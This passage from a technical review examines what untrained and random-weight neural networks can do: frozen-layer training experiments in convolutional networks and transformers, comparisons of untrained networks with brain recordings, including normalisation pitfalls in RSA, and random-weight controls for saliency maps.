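Gollwitzer and Dietrich used records of road traffic and electricity use to compare purely random weights with two ways of computing a neuron's weights from a pair of examples. Minimising the overlap between the neuron's responses to the two examples did consistently better than random weights, while maximising the distance between the responses did better in some settings and worse in others. Sampling weights from data therefore does not guarantee better features. The sampled weights also depend on the targets, so the network is no longer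 untrained, even though it uses no gradient descent.

In the main test, a layer of 750 neurons forecast four datasets at four distances into the future. The error measure is 1 for a model that always predicts the average. With one choice of response shape, the sampled network had a mean error of 0.492, compared with 0.463 for the same architecture trained by gradient descent, but was ten to a thousand times faster to fit. The sampled network did better on some of the longest forecasts, such as electricity use 96 steps ahead (0.370 against 0.570), although some of the gradient-trained networks had not fully converged. Gradient descent starting from the sampled weights gave the lowest mean error, 0.437.

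In separate classification tests, networks with two sampled hidden layers did worse than networks with one. Gollwitzer and Dietrich don't yet know why, and consider this a major weakness of the method.

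## Experiments: networks trained around frozen random weights

In a reservoir, all the trained weights come after the random ones. Researchers can also freeze other parts of a network at their random starting values and train the rest around them. These experiments test claim C.

These experiments usually aim to measure how much training a given part of a network improves performance. Researchers train one copy of the network in full and another with that part frozen, then attribute the difference in performance to the freezing. A large drop in performance shows that the trained parts could not compensate. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the trained parts may have compensated or the network may have been larger than the task required. One control replaces the frozen weights with zeros or the identity to test whether the random values contribute anything. Another trains the same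 number of weights elsewhere in the network to test whether their position matters.

### Convolutional networks with few trained weights

Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2018), in *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks*, froze most of the weights in several image networks. Most of their runs lasted only ten passes through the training data. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet reached 37 percent accuracy when they trained the final classifier and the batch-normalisation parameters, and 76 percent when they trained a block of middle layers instead. The block's position explains only part of this difference, because it has over a hundred times as many weights. In a full-length run, they set 60 percent of the filters to zero and trained the rest, and accuracy stayed close to the ordinary network's 96.2 percent. The network therefore had enough spare capacity to tolerate frozen filters even if they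 contributed nothing.

They also tried training only the batch-normalisation parameters. Batch normalisation normalises each channel (the output of one filter), then multiplies it by a number γ and adds a number β. Training normally adjusts both along with the filters. Training γ and β alone for ten passes through the data gave 61 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet and 30 percent with a Wide ResNet.

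Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, ran this experiment with full-length training and better controls. A 110-layer ResNet reached 69.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they trained only its 8,300 batch-normalisation parameters, out of 1.7 million in total, compared with 93.3 percent when they trained everything. An 866-layer ResNet trained the same way reached 82 percent. The position of the trained parameters mattered, because they had to train between 8 and 16 randomly chosen weights per channel to match the accuracy they got from the two batch-normalisation parameters.

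A filter has hundreds of weights, so changing two of them barely alters it, whereas γ and β control the whole channel. If a positive γⱼ scales channel j, a random weight wᵢⱼ in the next layer acts like a weight of wᵢⱼγⱼ. Training can therefore strengthen the channels useful to later filters and weaken the others. In Frankle and colleagues' networks, training also effectively disabled some of the random filters. Between a quarter and a third of the γ's ended up within 0.01 of zero, and setting them to exactly zero left accuracy unchanged.

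On ImageNet, they reached 0.8 percent accuracy by training only the final layer, or readout, of a random 200-layer ResNet, and at best 32 percent by also training the batch-normalisation parameters. A readout on untrained ResNet-18 features reached 10.3 percent, so the depth of their network or the way they fitted its readout probably widened the gap between their two results.

### The parts of a transformer

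Most recent experiments of this kind use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. The length of this vector is the network's width. The vectors pass through four kinds of component:

- The embeddings are tables of numbers. One table holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary, another holds a vector for each position, and the network starts from the sum of the two.
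- Attention layers move information between positions. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The score between two positions is the inner product of one's query and the other's key. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, converts them into shares that add up to 1. Each position then receives the average of the values, weighted by these shares.
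- MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, process each position separately with a small network that has one hidden layer.
- The unembedding is a linear layer that converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. It is the transformer's readout.

Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, froze these parts in turn in Turkish-to-English translation networks that used a single table for both embedding and unembedding. The figures are BLEU scores for a model with 213 million weights and one with 63 million.

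| Trained parts | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 24.3 | 23.9 |
| Attention and MLPs | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| Embeddings and MLPs | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Embeddings and attention | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Attention only | 21.5 | 20.0 |
| MLPs only | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| Embeddings only | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Freezing any one part of the larger model lowers its score by about two points at most. Freezing attention and the MLPs together lowers it by 20 points, so training either one can largely compensate for freezing the other. This compensation is weaker in the smaller model. Bogoychev also replaced frozen random matrices with diagonal ones, which made the models worse, so the random values contributed something. Freezing didn't make training faster overall, because the partly frozen models needed more passes through the data.

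### Training only the embeddings

Training only the embeddings failed at translation, but it works on some simpler tasks. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze every attention and MLP layer of a two-layer transformer and trained only its embeddings and unembedding. They call the result a random transformer. At a width of 1,024, it has 25.2 million frozen weights and between 90,000 and 630,000 trained ones, depending on the size of the vocabulary and the length of the input. They tested it on four tasks:

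- Modular addition: given two numbers from 0 to 198, give the remainder of their sum after division by 199.
- Needle in a haystack: read up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then give the value that belongs to a requested marker.
- Decimal addition: add two ten-digit numbers, digit by digit.
- Parenthesis balancing: decide whether every parenthesis in a sequence of up to 60 has a partner.

The table shows median test accuracy over ten random starts. In the last column, only the unembedding is trained, as in claim B.

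| Task | Random transformer, width 1,024 | Random transformer, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Unembedding only, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 0.4% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 27.3% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

At full width, the random transformer solves all four tasks. A fully trained LSTM of the same width managed only 53 percent on decimal addition. (The fully trained transformer of width 1,024 also reached 100 percent on the first three tasks, but only 92.3 percent on parentheses, probably because of poorly chosen training settings.)

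Some of the lower scores are less impressive than they look. In the needle task, picking one of the listed values at random is right about 14 percent of the time, so 17.7 percent is barely better than chance. When Zhong and Andreas replaced attention with a plain sum over the preceding tokens, a transformer still scored 26 percent on decimal addition and 97 percent on parentheses. On modular addition, training only the unembedding gave 48 percent accuracy on the training pairs but chance accuracy on new ones, so the readout memorised some answers without learning to add.

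Training only the embeddings and leaving the unembedding random was enough for every task except modular addition. In these experiments, training the weights before the random layers helped more than training the weights after them.

### How a random attention layer can find a match

Zhong and Andreas looked at how the random transformer solves the needle task. In the first layer, each value attends to the marker before it. In the second, the final token attends to the value whose marker matches it. Fully trained language models also use this two-step mechanism, which is called an induction head.

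A simplified case with one attention head shows how frozen weights can do the matching. The score between a requesting token with vector q and a marker with vector m is qᵀWm, where W is the product of the random query and key matrices. A random square matrix is invertible with probability one. Training can therefore set the vector of the token that requests marker m′ to

q = (Wᵀ)⁻¹m′,

and the score becomes m′ᵀW⁻¹Wm = m′·m. This is large if the two markers are the same and close to zero otherwise, provided the markers' embeddings are nearly orthogonal. The random matrix has cancelled out. This solution needs separate embeddings for a marker and for a request for that marker, which the task provides by using different tokens for them.

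For modular addition, training arranged the number embeddings in circles, as it does in fully trained networks. This suits the task because going around a circle returns to the start, just as counting past 198 returns to 0. If each number corresponds to an angle, adding two angles gives the angle of the right answer.

### Do the embeddings do all the learning?

The embeddings in these networks are trained, and all the task-specific information comes from training. But an embedding table only assigns each token a fixed vector, regardless of the other tokens, so another part of the network has to combine the vectors to solve the task.

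For modular addition, simply adding the vectors is provably not enough. If the frozen layers did only that, the score of an answer c for the numbers a and b would have the form g_c(a) + h_c(b). The sum of the correct answers' scores over all 199² pairs would then contain each g_c(a) and each h_c(b) exactly once. The same is true of the sum for the answers that are one too high. The two sums are therefore equal, so the correct answer can't have the higher score for every pair. A network that gets every pair right must combine the two numbers nonlinearly, and in a random transformer only the frozen layers can do that.

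The trained embeddings can't have stored the answers to decimal addition, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers and only about 104,000 trained weights. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random layers can already perform the task and that training only has to find a suitable encoding for the inputs and outputs.

That is true, but "already" can be misleading. A wide random network can compute many different functions depending on how its inputs are encoded, and finding the right encoding takes thousands of training steps. In the matching example, the random matrix drops out, and the comparison relies on the inner product and the softmax, which are part of every attention layer. The success of random transformers may therefore depend more on the architecture than on the particular random weights, as long as there are enough of them. Bogoychev's translation results also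 show that good embeddings are not always enough, although his networks were at a disadvantage because a single table had to both encode the inputs and read out the answers.

### Where random transformers fall short

Random transformers are poor at storing arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas paired each of 262,144 two-number keys with a random value from 1 to 512, so each value takes 9 bits to record. A fully trained transformer of width 128 memorised 80.5 percent of the values, and a random one memorised 4.5 percent. The fully trained transformer stored 2.88 bits per trained weight and the random one 0.41, so the random transformer's smaller number of trained weights does not fully explain the gap.

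Random transformers also fall far behind fully trained ones on ordinary language. Zhong and Andreas trained both kinds on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by language models. They measured loss as the average negative log probability that the network gives to the correct next token. A random transformer of width 512, with about 10 million trained weights, reached a loss of 2.64. A fully trained transformer needed only a width of 32 and about 0.7 million weights to do as well, and larger ones reached 1.35. Random transformers with two frozen layers had a lower loss than those with four. The random transformer's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but made little sense.

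Zhong and Andreas explain both the successes and the failures by what they call subspace selection. Training the embeddings steers the network's activity into a few directions, and within this small subspace the random layers compute something close to the target. All four algorithmic tasks need few dimensions, and six are enough in principle for modular addition. A fully trained transformer of width 16 can build a circuit for modular addition, but a random one needs many more dimensions to contain a usable version by chance. Memorising facts and modelling language need more dimensions than this mechanism can supply.

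The measurements support this only in part. In the language task, ten directions accounted for 30 to 32 percent of the variance in the random transformer's layers and 18 to 27 percent in the fully trained one's. The ten most variable units accounted for only about 3 percent in the random transformer, so the subspace is spread across many units, unlike the small subnetworks that pruning produces. But concentration is not specific to random transformers. In the needle task, the fully trained network was far more concentrated, with 84 percent of the variance in ten directions after the first layer, compared with 30 percent in the random one.

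In a second, more direct test of the idea, Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings of a random transformer to imitate smaller, randomly generated ones. The error rose sharply as the width of the target increased from 12 to 16 to 32, which is what one would expect if the imitation has to fit into a small subspace.

### Random queries and keys

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze smaller parts of the transformer to see what each contributes. Fu, Guo and colleagues, in *What can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, had already analysed a single attention layer as a random-feature model, with ReLU in place of the softmax. Dong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with three variants:

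- Frozen-QK keeps the query and key matrices at their random values and trains everything else.
- Frozen-MLP keeps the MLP layers random and trains everything else.
- MixiT replaces the attention scores themselves with fixed random numbers, so each position always draws on the others in the same proportions, whatever the text. Everything else is trained.

Frozen-QK and MixiT both involve "random attention", but in Frozen-QK the scores still depend on the tokens, and training can change the vectors that enter the random matrices. MixiT's scores do not depend on the input at all.

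The table reports language results as log perplexity, the same loss as for TinyStories, on Wikipedia articles (Wikitext) and educational web pages (Fineweb-edu). Retrieval is the needle task with up to 30 pairs. In the k-hop task, the network has to find the last occurrence of a symbol, move to the symbol after it, and repeat several times.

| Model | Wikitext (lower is better) | Fineweb-edu (lower is better) | Retrieval | k-hop |
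|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.78 | 3.05 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Frozen-QK | 3.07 | 3.16 | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| MixiT | 3.73 | 4.08 | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Frozen-MLP | – | – | 100% | 99.9% |

Frozen-QK, which keeps the query and key weights frozen, comes close to the standard model. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Freezing these weights raises perplexity from 21 to 24 on Fineweb-edu, and the gap is larger on Wikitext, where it rises from 16 to 22. Frozen-QK also forms induction heads, although its retrieval accuracy drops sooner than the standard model's as the list of pairs gets longer. It processed about 24 percent more training examples per second than the standard model.

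This is a much weaker test of random weights than the random transformer. The query and key matrices hold only about an eighth of the weights in each layer, and training can adapt the embeddings and preceding layers to them, much as it did in the matching example. The result shows that queries and keys need little training when everything around them is trained, but not that random attention could support a language model by itself.

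MixiT fails at retrieval, where its 11 percent accuracy is no better than picking one of the listed values at random. Its attention scores are the same for every input, so it cannot locate a marker. Yet it reached 100 percent on decimal and modular addition, and it scored 92.6 percent at judging whether a Yelp review is positive, slightly above the standard model's 90.6 percent. In the addition tasks, the digits or numbers to combine are always at the same positions, so fixed scores are enough. For reviews, the overall choice of words apparently matters more than how the words relate to each other. More attention heads help on some tasks, since each head mixes the positions differently. On parenthesis balancing, accuracy rose from 78 percent with 4 heads to 92 percent with 256.

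The MLPs matter most for memorisation. With two layers of width 128, the standard model memorised every value, Frozen-QK 69 percent, MixiT 67 percent and Frozen-MLP 19 percent. This equals 2.98 bits per trained weight for the standard model, 2.25 for Frozen-QK, 2.18 for MixiT and 1.13 for Frozen-MLP. One sentence in the September 2025 version of the paper swaps the figures for Frozen-QK and Frozen-MLP, but the accuracies and weight counts in its table confirm the order given here. Because the standard model memorised everything, its true capacity may be higher than 2.98 bits per trained weight.

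Dong and colleagues also state a theorem that one layer with random queries and keys, plus a trained MLP, can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens. The theorem sets no limit on the number of attention heads, so it doesn't show that a layer of practical size is enough. The formula in the proof also contains no explicit position information. Without such information, swapping the first two tokens would leave the layer's output at the third token unchanged, so the theorem can hold only if the token vectors themselves indicate their positions.

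The same study suggests why extra layers don't help random transformers. On decimal addition, accuracy fell from 100 percent with two frozen layers to 24 percent with eight. The vectors of different tokens also became more alike with depth, much as angles shrink in random ReLU networks. MixiT, whose random scores were scaled to prevent this, stayed at 100 percent with 16 layers.

### Prompting a random transformer

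One can also leave every weight random, including the embeddings and the unembedding, and change only the input by adding a soft prompt, a list of vectors placed in front of it. These vectors can contain any numbers and need not correspond to words. In August 2026, Hsu and Lai proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a suitable soft prompt can make a random one-layer transformer approximate any function in a broad class.

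The proof makes attention imitate kernel regression. Given n examples with inputs xᵢ and known values yᵢ, kernel regression predicts the value at a new input x as a weighted average of the yᵢ, where example i has the weight exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²). The number h sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Attention also computes a weighted average with exponential weights, so it is enough to make the exponents agree. Expanding the square gives

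−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h² = −‖x‖²/2h² + x·xᵢ/h² − ‖xᵢ‖²/2h².

The first term on the right is the same for every example, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their total. The rest is a linear function of x plus a constant, and so is the attention score between x and a prompt vector.

Each example gets one prompt vector. If the inputs have d coordinates, this vector has to satisfy d + 2 linear equations: d for the coefficients of x, one for the constant, and one that makes its contribution to the output equal yᵢ. The number of unknowns is the network's width. With Gaussian weights, the equations have a solution with probability one as long as the width is at least d + 2. Hsu and Lai's experiments had 5 equations and usually 256 unknowns.

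The new input also attends to itself, which has no counterpart in kernel regression. Adding a constant b to the scores of all the prompt vectors multiplies their weights by eᵇ, so the input's own contribution becomes negligible when b is large. This requires longer prompt vectors.

The theorem assumes that the inputs lie on a smooth, bounded surface, that the examples are spread evenly over it, and that any noise in their values is bounded. The target function may have kinks but no jumps. More precisely, its values at two points can differ by at most a constant times the distance between them to the power α, for some α between 0 and 1. On a surface of dimension k, the average squared error is then at most proportional to

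n^(−2α/(2α + k)),

apart from logarithmic factors. With α = 1, halving this bound takes 4 times as many prompt vectors on a two-dimensional surface and 64 times as many on a ten-dimensional one. The prompt vectors also get longer as n grows, in proportion to √n in the two-dimensional case. A wider network first allows shorter prompt vectors and then requires longer ones, because the input's attention to itself grows with the width.

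The title's "training-free" means without gradient descent. The prompt still contains the training data, with one vector per example, and computing it requires knowing every weight of the network. The network then looks up the stored examples near the input and averages their values. As in the matching example, the random matrices contribute little beyond being invertible, or at least having enough independent rows. The theorem covers a single attention head without MLP layers, normalisation or the skip connections that carry vectors past a layer in ordinary transformers. It also doesn't show that a prompt made of words could do the same.

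In tests with a smooth function on a sphere, the constructed prompts gave almost the same error as kernel regression. When the embedding and unembedding were simple fixed maps, prompts found by gradient descent did slightly better than the constructed ones as the number of examples grew, so the construction probably uses more vectors than necessary. When those maps were random too, gradient descent failed to find a useful prompt, almost certainly because the attention scores were too large. Hsu and Lai do not establish how few prompt vectors are enough for a given accuracy.

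## Observation: untrained networks compared with brain recordings

To compare a network's hidden features with brain activity, neuroscientists record from people or monkeys who look at pictures, listen to sounds or read sentences, then run the same material through the network. Trained networks predict these recordings well. Testing an untrained copy of the same network shows how much of this success comes from the architecture.

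Many of these recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel's signal averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons over several seconds. Signals from the eyes enter the cortex at the primary visual area (V1), where neurons respond to simple local patterns such as edges. Later areas, such as the lateral occipital complex (LOC) and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), respond more to whole objects.

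### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

In regression, researchers fit a linear readout from the network's features to each voxel's or electrode's responses to some of the stimuli. They then use it to predict the responses to the remaining stimuli and correlate the predictions with the recordings. For an untrained network, this is claim B with brain activity in place of labels.

Because recordings are noisy, even a perfect model can't reach a correlation of 1. Suppose a neuron's responses to two presentations of the same stimuli correlate at 0.25. The stimulus then accounts for a quarter of the variance in each response, and a perfect model correlates with the responses to a single presentation at √0.25 = 0.5. The square root appears because the recording is noisy and the model isn't. Researchers often divide a model's score by this ceiling.

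In its basic form, representational similarity analysis (RSA) requires no fitting. For each pair of stimuli, researchers compute how much the network's two activation patterns differ and how much the brain's two patterns differ, often as 1 minus the correlation across units or voxels. A set of 720 images gives 258,840 pairs. The RSA score is the rank correlation between the network's dissimilarities and the brain's.

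Regression and RSA can disagree even without noise. Suppose a brain area has two voxels with responses x and y, and a network has two features, x and 10y. Regression predicts both voxels perfectly because the readout can shrink the second feature. In RSA, the network's dissimilarities depend almost entirely on y, so the score is lower. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) describe such a network as having the right features in the wrong proportions.

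A high score on either measure means that the network resembles the brain under that measure for the stimuli tested, not that it can do what the brain area does. Regression can give a high score because a few features vary with the responses, and RSA can give one because both systems separate bright images from dark ones.

### Wide convolutional networks before training

In November 2025, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner reported in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* that untrained convolutional networks can rival trained ones at predicting activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and humans. The networks needed many channels and pooling to compress the image in space. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary in the same journal, took the study as evidence that structure alone can help explain why networks resemble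 brains.

Widening transformers and fully connected networks brought little benefit, even though it gave the readout more coefficients to fit. The kind of random feature therefore matters as well as the number, and convolution with pooling suits random filters here as it does in image classification.

*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* (2025) describes random-weight networks that scored higher than pretrained classifiers on both regression and RSA. However, an evolutionary search had selected their architectures for similarity to brain data, so the networks depended on that data even though their weights were untrained, just as the best of a hundred random classifiers depends on the labels used to pick it.

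### An untrained advantage that came from normalisation

Two papers from 2026 went further and claimed that training makes networks less like V1. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, April 2026) reported an RSA score of 0.053 for a small untrained convolutional network and 0.022 for the same network after training. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, May 2026) reported that similarity to V1 fell within one pass through the training data, and that some learning rules preserved more of it than others.

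Leutenegger has since revised both claims. A software error had produced the apparent advantage of those learning rules, and the untrained network's lead depends on the method of analysis.

Even if the April scores are accurate, they are weak evidence about function. The average brightness of each image, a single number, scored 0.054 on the same V1 data, as high as the untrained network. That network also performed at chance on CIFAR-10, while the trained one classified 75 percent of the test images correctly.

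*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (Leutenegger, November 2026) retested the claim on two fMRI datasets. THINGS, the dataset used for the original claim, contains recordings of three people viewing 720 photographs of objects. The Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) contains recordings of eight people viewing photographs of scenes, 515 of which were used in this analysis.

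For the regression test, he divided each of the 32 channel maps in the network's first layer into a grid, averaged the activations within each cell, and fitted a ridge readout. The trained network scored higher than the untrained one at all four grid sizes in THINGS and all three in NSD, where it scored higher for all eight people. He had fixed the analysis plan in advance but already knew some of the THINGS results when he ran the analysis, so the agreement in NSD is important.

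The table shows the typical correlation between predicted and measured V1 responses with a 4 by 4 grid.

| Features | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and local contrast | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Trained network | 0.086 | 0.395 |
| Untrained network | 0.043 | 0.342 |

The best predictor was a pair of maps, one of brightness and one of local contrast, which together give 32 numbers per image on this grid, compared with 512 for the networks. This baseline beat both networks at every grid size in both datasets, so V1 scores in these data are a poor test of what training contributes.

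The RSA results depended on the distance measure and normalisation. Leutenegger compared 28 combinations of the two. On THINGS, the untrained network was clearly ahead in 5, clearly behind in 9, and not clearly different in 14. On NSD, with that dataset's standard normalisation, it was clearly ahead in none and clearly behind in 13.

### How a shared response profile misleads RSA

Some voxels respond strongly to almost any image and others weakly, so all the response patterns share a common profile. Write the pattern for image i as aᵢp + sᵢ, where p is the shared profile, aᵢ is how strongly the image drives the area, and sᵢ is the part specific to that image. Assume that p and all the s's have length 1, average zero across voxels, and are perpendicular to one another. The correlation between the patterns for images i and j is then

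aᵢaⱼ / √((aᵢ² + 1)(aⱼ² + 1)).

Two images that both drive the area strongly, with a = 3, have a correlation of 0.9 and so a dissimilarity of 0.1. Two images with a = 1 have a dissimilarity of 0.5. The images in the first pair have no more in common than those in the second, and if we remove the shared profile, both pairs have a dissimilarity of 1. The profile makes RSA more sensitive to how strongly each image drives the area and less sensitive to which voxels respond to which image.

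The same thing happens in a network whose channels have different average activations. In THINGS, these averages accounted for 71 percent of the mean squared activation in the untrained network and 64 percent in the trained one. Response strength therefore dominated the dissimilarities more in the untrained network. The two networks were about equally good at matching which images drove V1 strongly. But when response strength also dominated the brain's dissimilarities, the untrained network's dissimilarity table was more similar to the brain's.

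Leutenegger's original analysis accidentally left the shared profile in. He normalised each voxel over all trials from the experiment's 12 sessions, but the 720 images all came from one session. Each voxel's average for that session differed from its overall average, and the difference remained in every pattern. NSD's standard procedure normalises each session separately.

He then recorded a prediction, before loading the unnormalised data, that leaving the profile in would give the untrained network an advantage in NSD too. The table gives the untrained network's RSA score minus the trained network's, using single presentations of each image.

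| Normalisation of each voxel | THINGS | NSD |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Over all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

Without normalisation, the untrained network led in all eight people in NSD. When Leutenegger statistically removed the effect of response strength from both the network's and the brain's dissimilarities, the difference fell from +0.116 to −0.009. (Normalising over all sessions was enough in NSD because its images were spread over 30 sessions.)

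Standardising the network's channels also removed the advantage. In THINGS, with the original brain data, it changed the difference from +0.030 to −0.011.

Regression does not have this problem, because the readout's constant for each voxel absorbs the constant that the shared profile adds. Adding a constant to a voxel also doesn't change the score, which is a correlation across images within that voxel.

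The explanation is convincing for the case Leutenegger set out to explain, but it doesn't account for every result. With straight-line distance instead of correlation, the untrained network still led by 0.023 in THINGS, though not in NSD. Subtracting a shared profile can't change the straight-line distance between two patterns, so the lead in THINGS must have another cause. Of the 88 predictions that Leutenegger recorded in advance and tested, 24 failed, and he lists them all.

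His results also don't refute those of Kazemian and colleagues, which concern networks with many more channels than his own small network and the six standard image networks he tested. A readout on 32 random channels may do worse than one on 32 trained channels, but a readout on a much wider random layer may still match the trained one.

### Later visual areas

Training makes a clearer difference in brain areas that respond to objects. Storrs and colleagues compared nine image networks, from 8 to 201 layers deep, with activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of 24 people viewing 62 images. Trained networks accounted for 57 percent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones.

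Storrs and colleagues used RSA but added a fitting step, in which they learned how much weight to give each feature combination and each layer, then tested the result on new images and new people. Fitting improved the match by a further 124 percent. After training and fitting, all nine architectures did about equally well. The size of the gain from fitting suggests that trained networks contain many of the right features in the wrong proportions, so a comparison without fitting can underestimate them.

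Other evidence mostly agrees. Farahat (2025), in a doctoral thesis at Radboud University, concludes that random-weight convolutional networks predict early visual cortex well if they are complex enough, but not late visual cortex. In NSD, Leutenegger's trained network also outperformed the untrained one in an object-selective area for all eight people. However, Truzzi and Cusack (2020) found in *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled by untrained …* that an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, resembled IT more closely than trained versions did. They also compared representations without fitting, so it would be worth checking how much their result depends on normalisation.

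Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reversed the comparison, predicting network features from brain activity. They studied 20 copies of ResNet-18, each initialized with different random weights, before and after training. For each independent direction in which a network's activations varied, they measured how well the other networks and fMRI activity from the visual cortex could each predict it.

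The untrained copies shared many directions, as expected, because they all received the same photographs and wide random layers produce nearly the same kernel on every draw of the weights. But brain activity predicted these directions much less well than it predicted the ones shared by trained networks. Agreement between random networks can therefore come from regularities in the images and the architecture, and is not in itself evidence that the networks resemble the brain.

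### Auditory cortex

In *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2025) tested six speech-recognition networks on electrode recordings from squirrel monkeys. Each electrode picked up the spikes of a few neurons. The monkeys heard English sentences and monkey calls. A linear readout used a quarter of a second of network activity to predict the number of spikes in each 50-millisecond window.

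Trained networks predicted the spikes better than untrained ones in almost every layer, even for monkey calls, although they had been trained on speech.

The gap was much smaller for networks that receive a spectrogram, which lists the strength of each frequency over time, than for networks that receive the raw sound wave. The inner ear also separates sounds into frequencies. A network that receives the raw wave has to learn to do something similar, and random weights are unlikely to do it. A spectrogram already separates the frequencies, so an untrained network that receives one starts with much of what it needs.

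This makes the raw-input baseline important here too. Ahmed and colleagues point out that standard starting weights are small and the biases usually zero. Many activation functions are nearly straight lines close to zero, so the first few untrained layers mostly recombine their inputs linearly. A linear readout on these layers should therefore do about as well as a linear readout on the spectrogram itself, and this is what they found for three of the four networks with spectrogram input. The fourth used a kind of spectrogram that predicts neural activity less well. (The argument doesn't apply to ReLU, because of its kink at zero.)

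Some earlier studies made their untrained control by shuffling the weights of a trained network instead of drawing new ones. Ahmed and colleagues found that, in one network, the shuffled version predicted responses to monkey calls much worse than a version with newly drawn weights. Trained weights are typically larger, and after shuffling they can push units into the flat parts of their activation functions, where different inputs produce nearly the same output. A shuffled control can therefore make training appear more beneficial than it is.

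### Language and the meaning of "untrained"

In language, whether an untrained network predicts brain responses at all can depend on its starting weights. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer, with fMRI recordings of people reading sentences. They used regression to predict the responses of voxels in areas that respond to language from the network's activations at the last word of each sentence.

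Hosseini and colleagues tested two untrained networks with the same architecture as the trained model. The first used the standard starting weights from a popular software library and predicted brain activity well above chance, though significantly worse than the trained model. The second, with all its weights drawn from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, scored about zero.

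The difference probably has to do with layer normalisation, which rescales the activations at each position and then multiplies each one by a weight. These weights start at 1 in the standard version, but in the other they were drawn from the same narrow distribution around 0 as the other weights. Hosseini and colleagues checked that activity still reached the later layers, and found that changing the distribution's standard deviation made little difference. They suggest that some untrained networks score above zero because their starting weights make the representations of different sentences more alike.

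Above-chance prediction by an untrained transformer is not evidence that its architecture alone captures how the brain processes language, because the experiment also tests the standard starting weights, which developers chose because networks learn well from them. Hosseini and colleagues argue that a trained model's score is not meaningful either if it is no better than an untrained model's, and that researchers should look at how much the trained model improves on the untrained one.

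They applied this reasoning to one of their own tests, which used the network to predict how long people take to read each word. Both untrained versions did reliably better than chance, including the one that predicted no brain activity. A network could apparently pass the test without representing the language, so they moved the test to the supplement.

Training clearly affected the brain scores. A model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears in ten years, predicted the fMRI responses about as well as the fully trained model. Models trained on 1 million or 10 million words did significantly worse.

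Some convolutional networks have preset filters, such as the wavelets in the networks of Guth and colleagues. These filters are untrained but not random, and they give the network information about images that random filters would not. A study of untrained networks should therefore report where every fixed value came from.

On test images, batch normalisation usually relies on averages stored during training, which an untrained network doesn't have. Researchers can leave these averages at their default values or estimate them by passing images through the network without changing its weights. Leutenegger tried both. In one person's V1 data, the two untrained versions differed by 0.047 in RSA, more than the 0.028 by which the default version led the trained network. With a ridge readout, the two untrained versions differed by only 0.002.

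## Controls: untrained networks as a test of interpretability methods

Interpretability research examines a trained network's weights and activations to work out what it has learned. As in the brain comparisons, an untrained copy of the network is a useful control. If a method gives the same result on random weights, the result does not depend on training, so it is not evidence of what the network learned. The trained network may still have learned what the researchers think it did, but they need a different method to show it.

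### Saliency maps

This control became well known through saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered for an image network's answer. The simplest map is the gradient of the class score, which measures how fast the score changes with each pixel. Guided backpropagation computes the same gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. GradCAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions.

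Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps at each stage. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95 percent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

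Gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

A network with a single 3 by 3 filter, followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions, shows how edges can appear in a gradient map. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. This pattern is constant within a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map outlines objects even if the filter is random.

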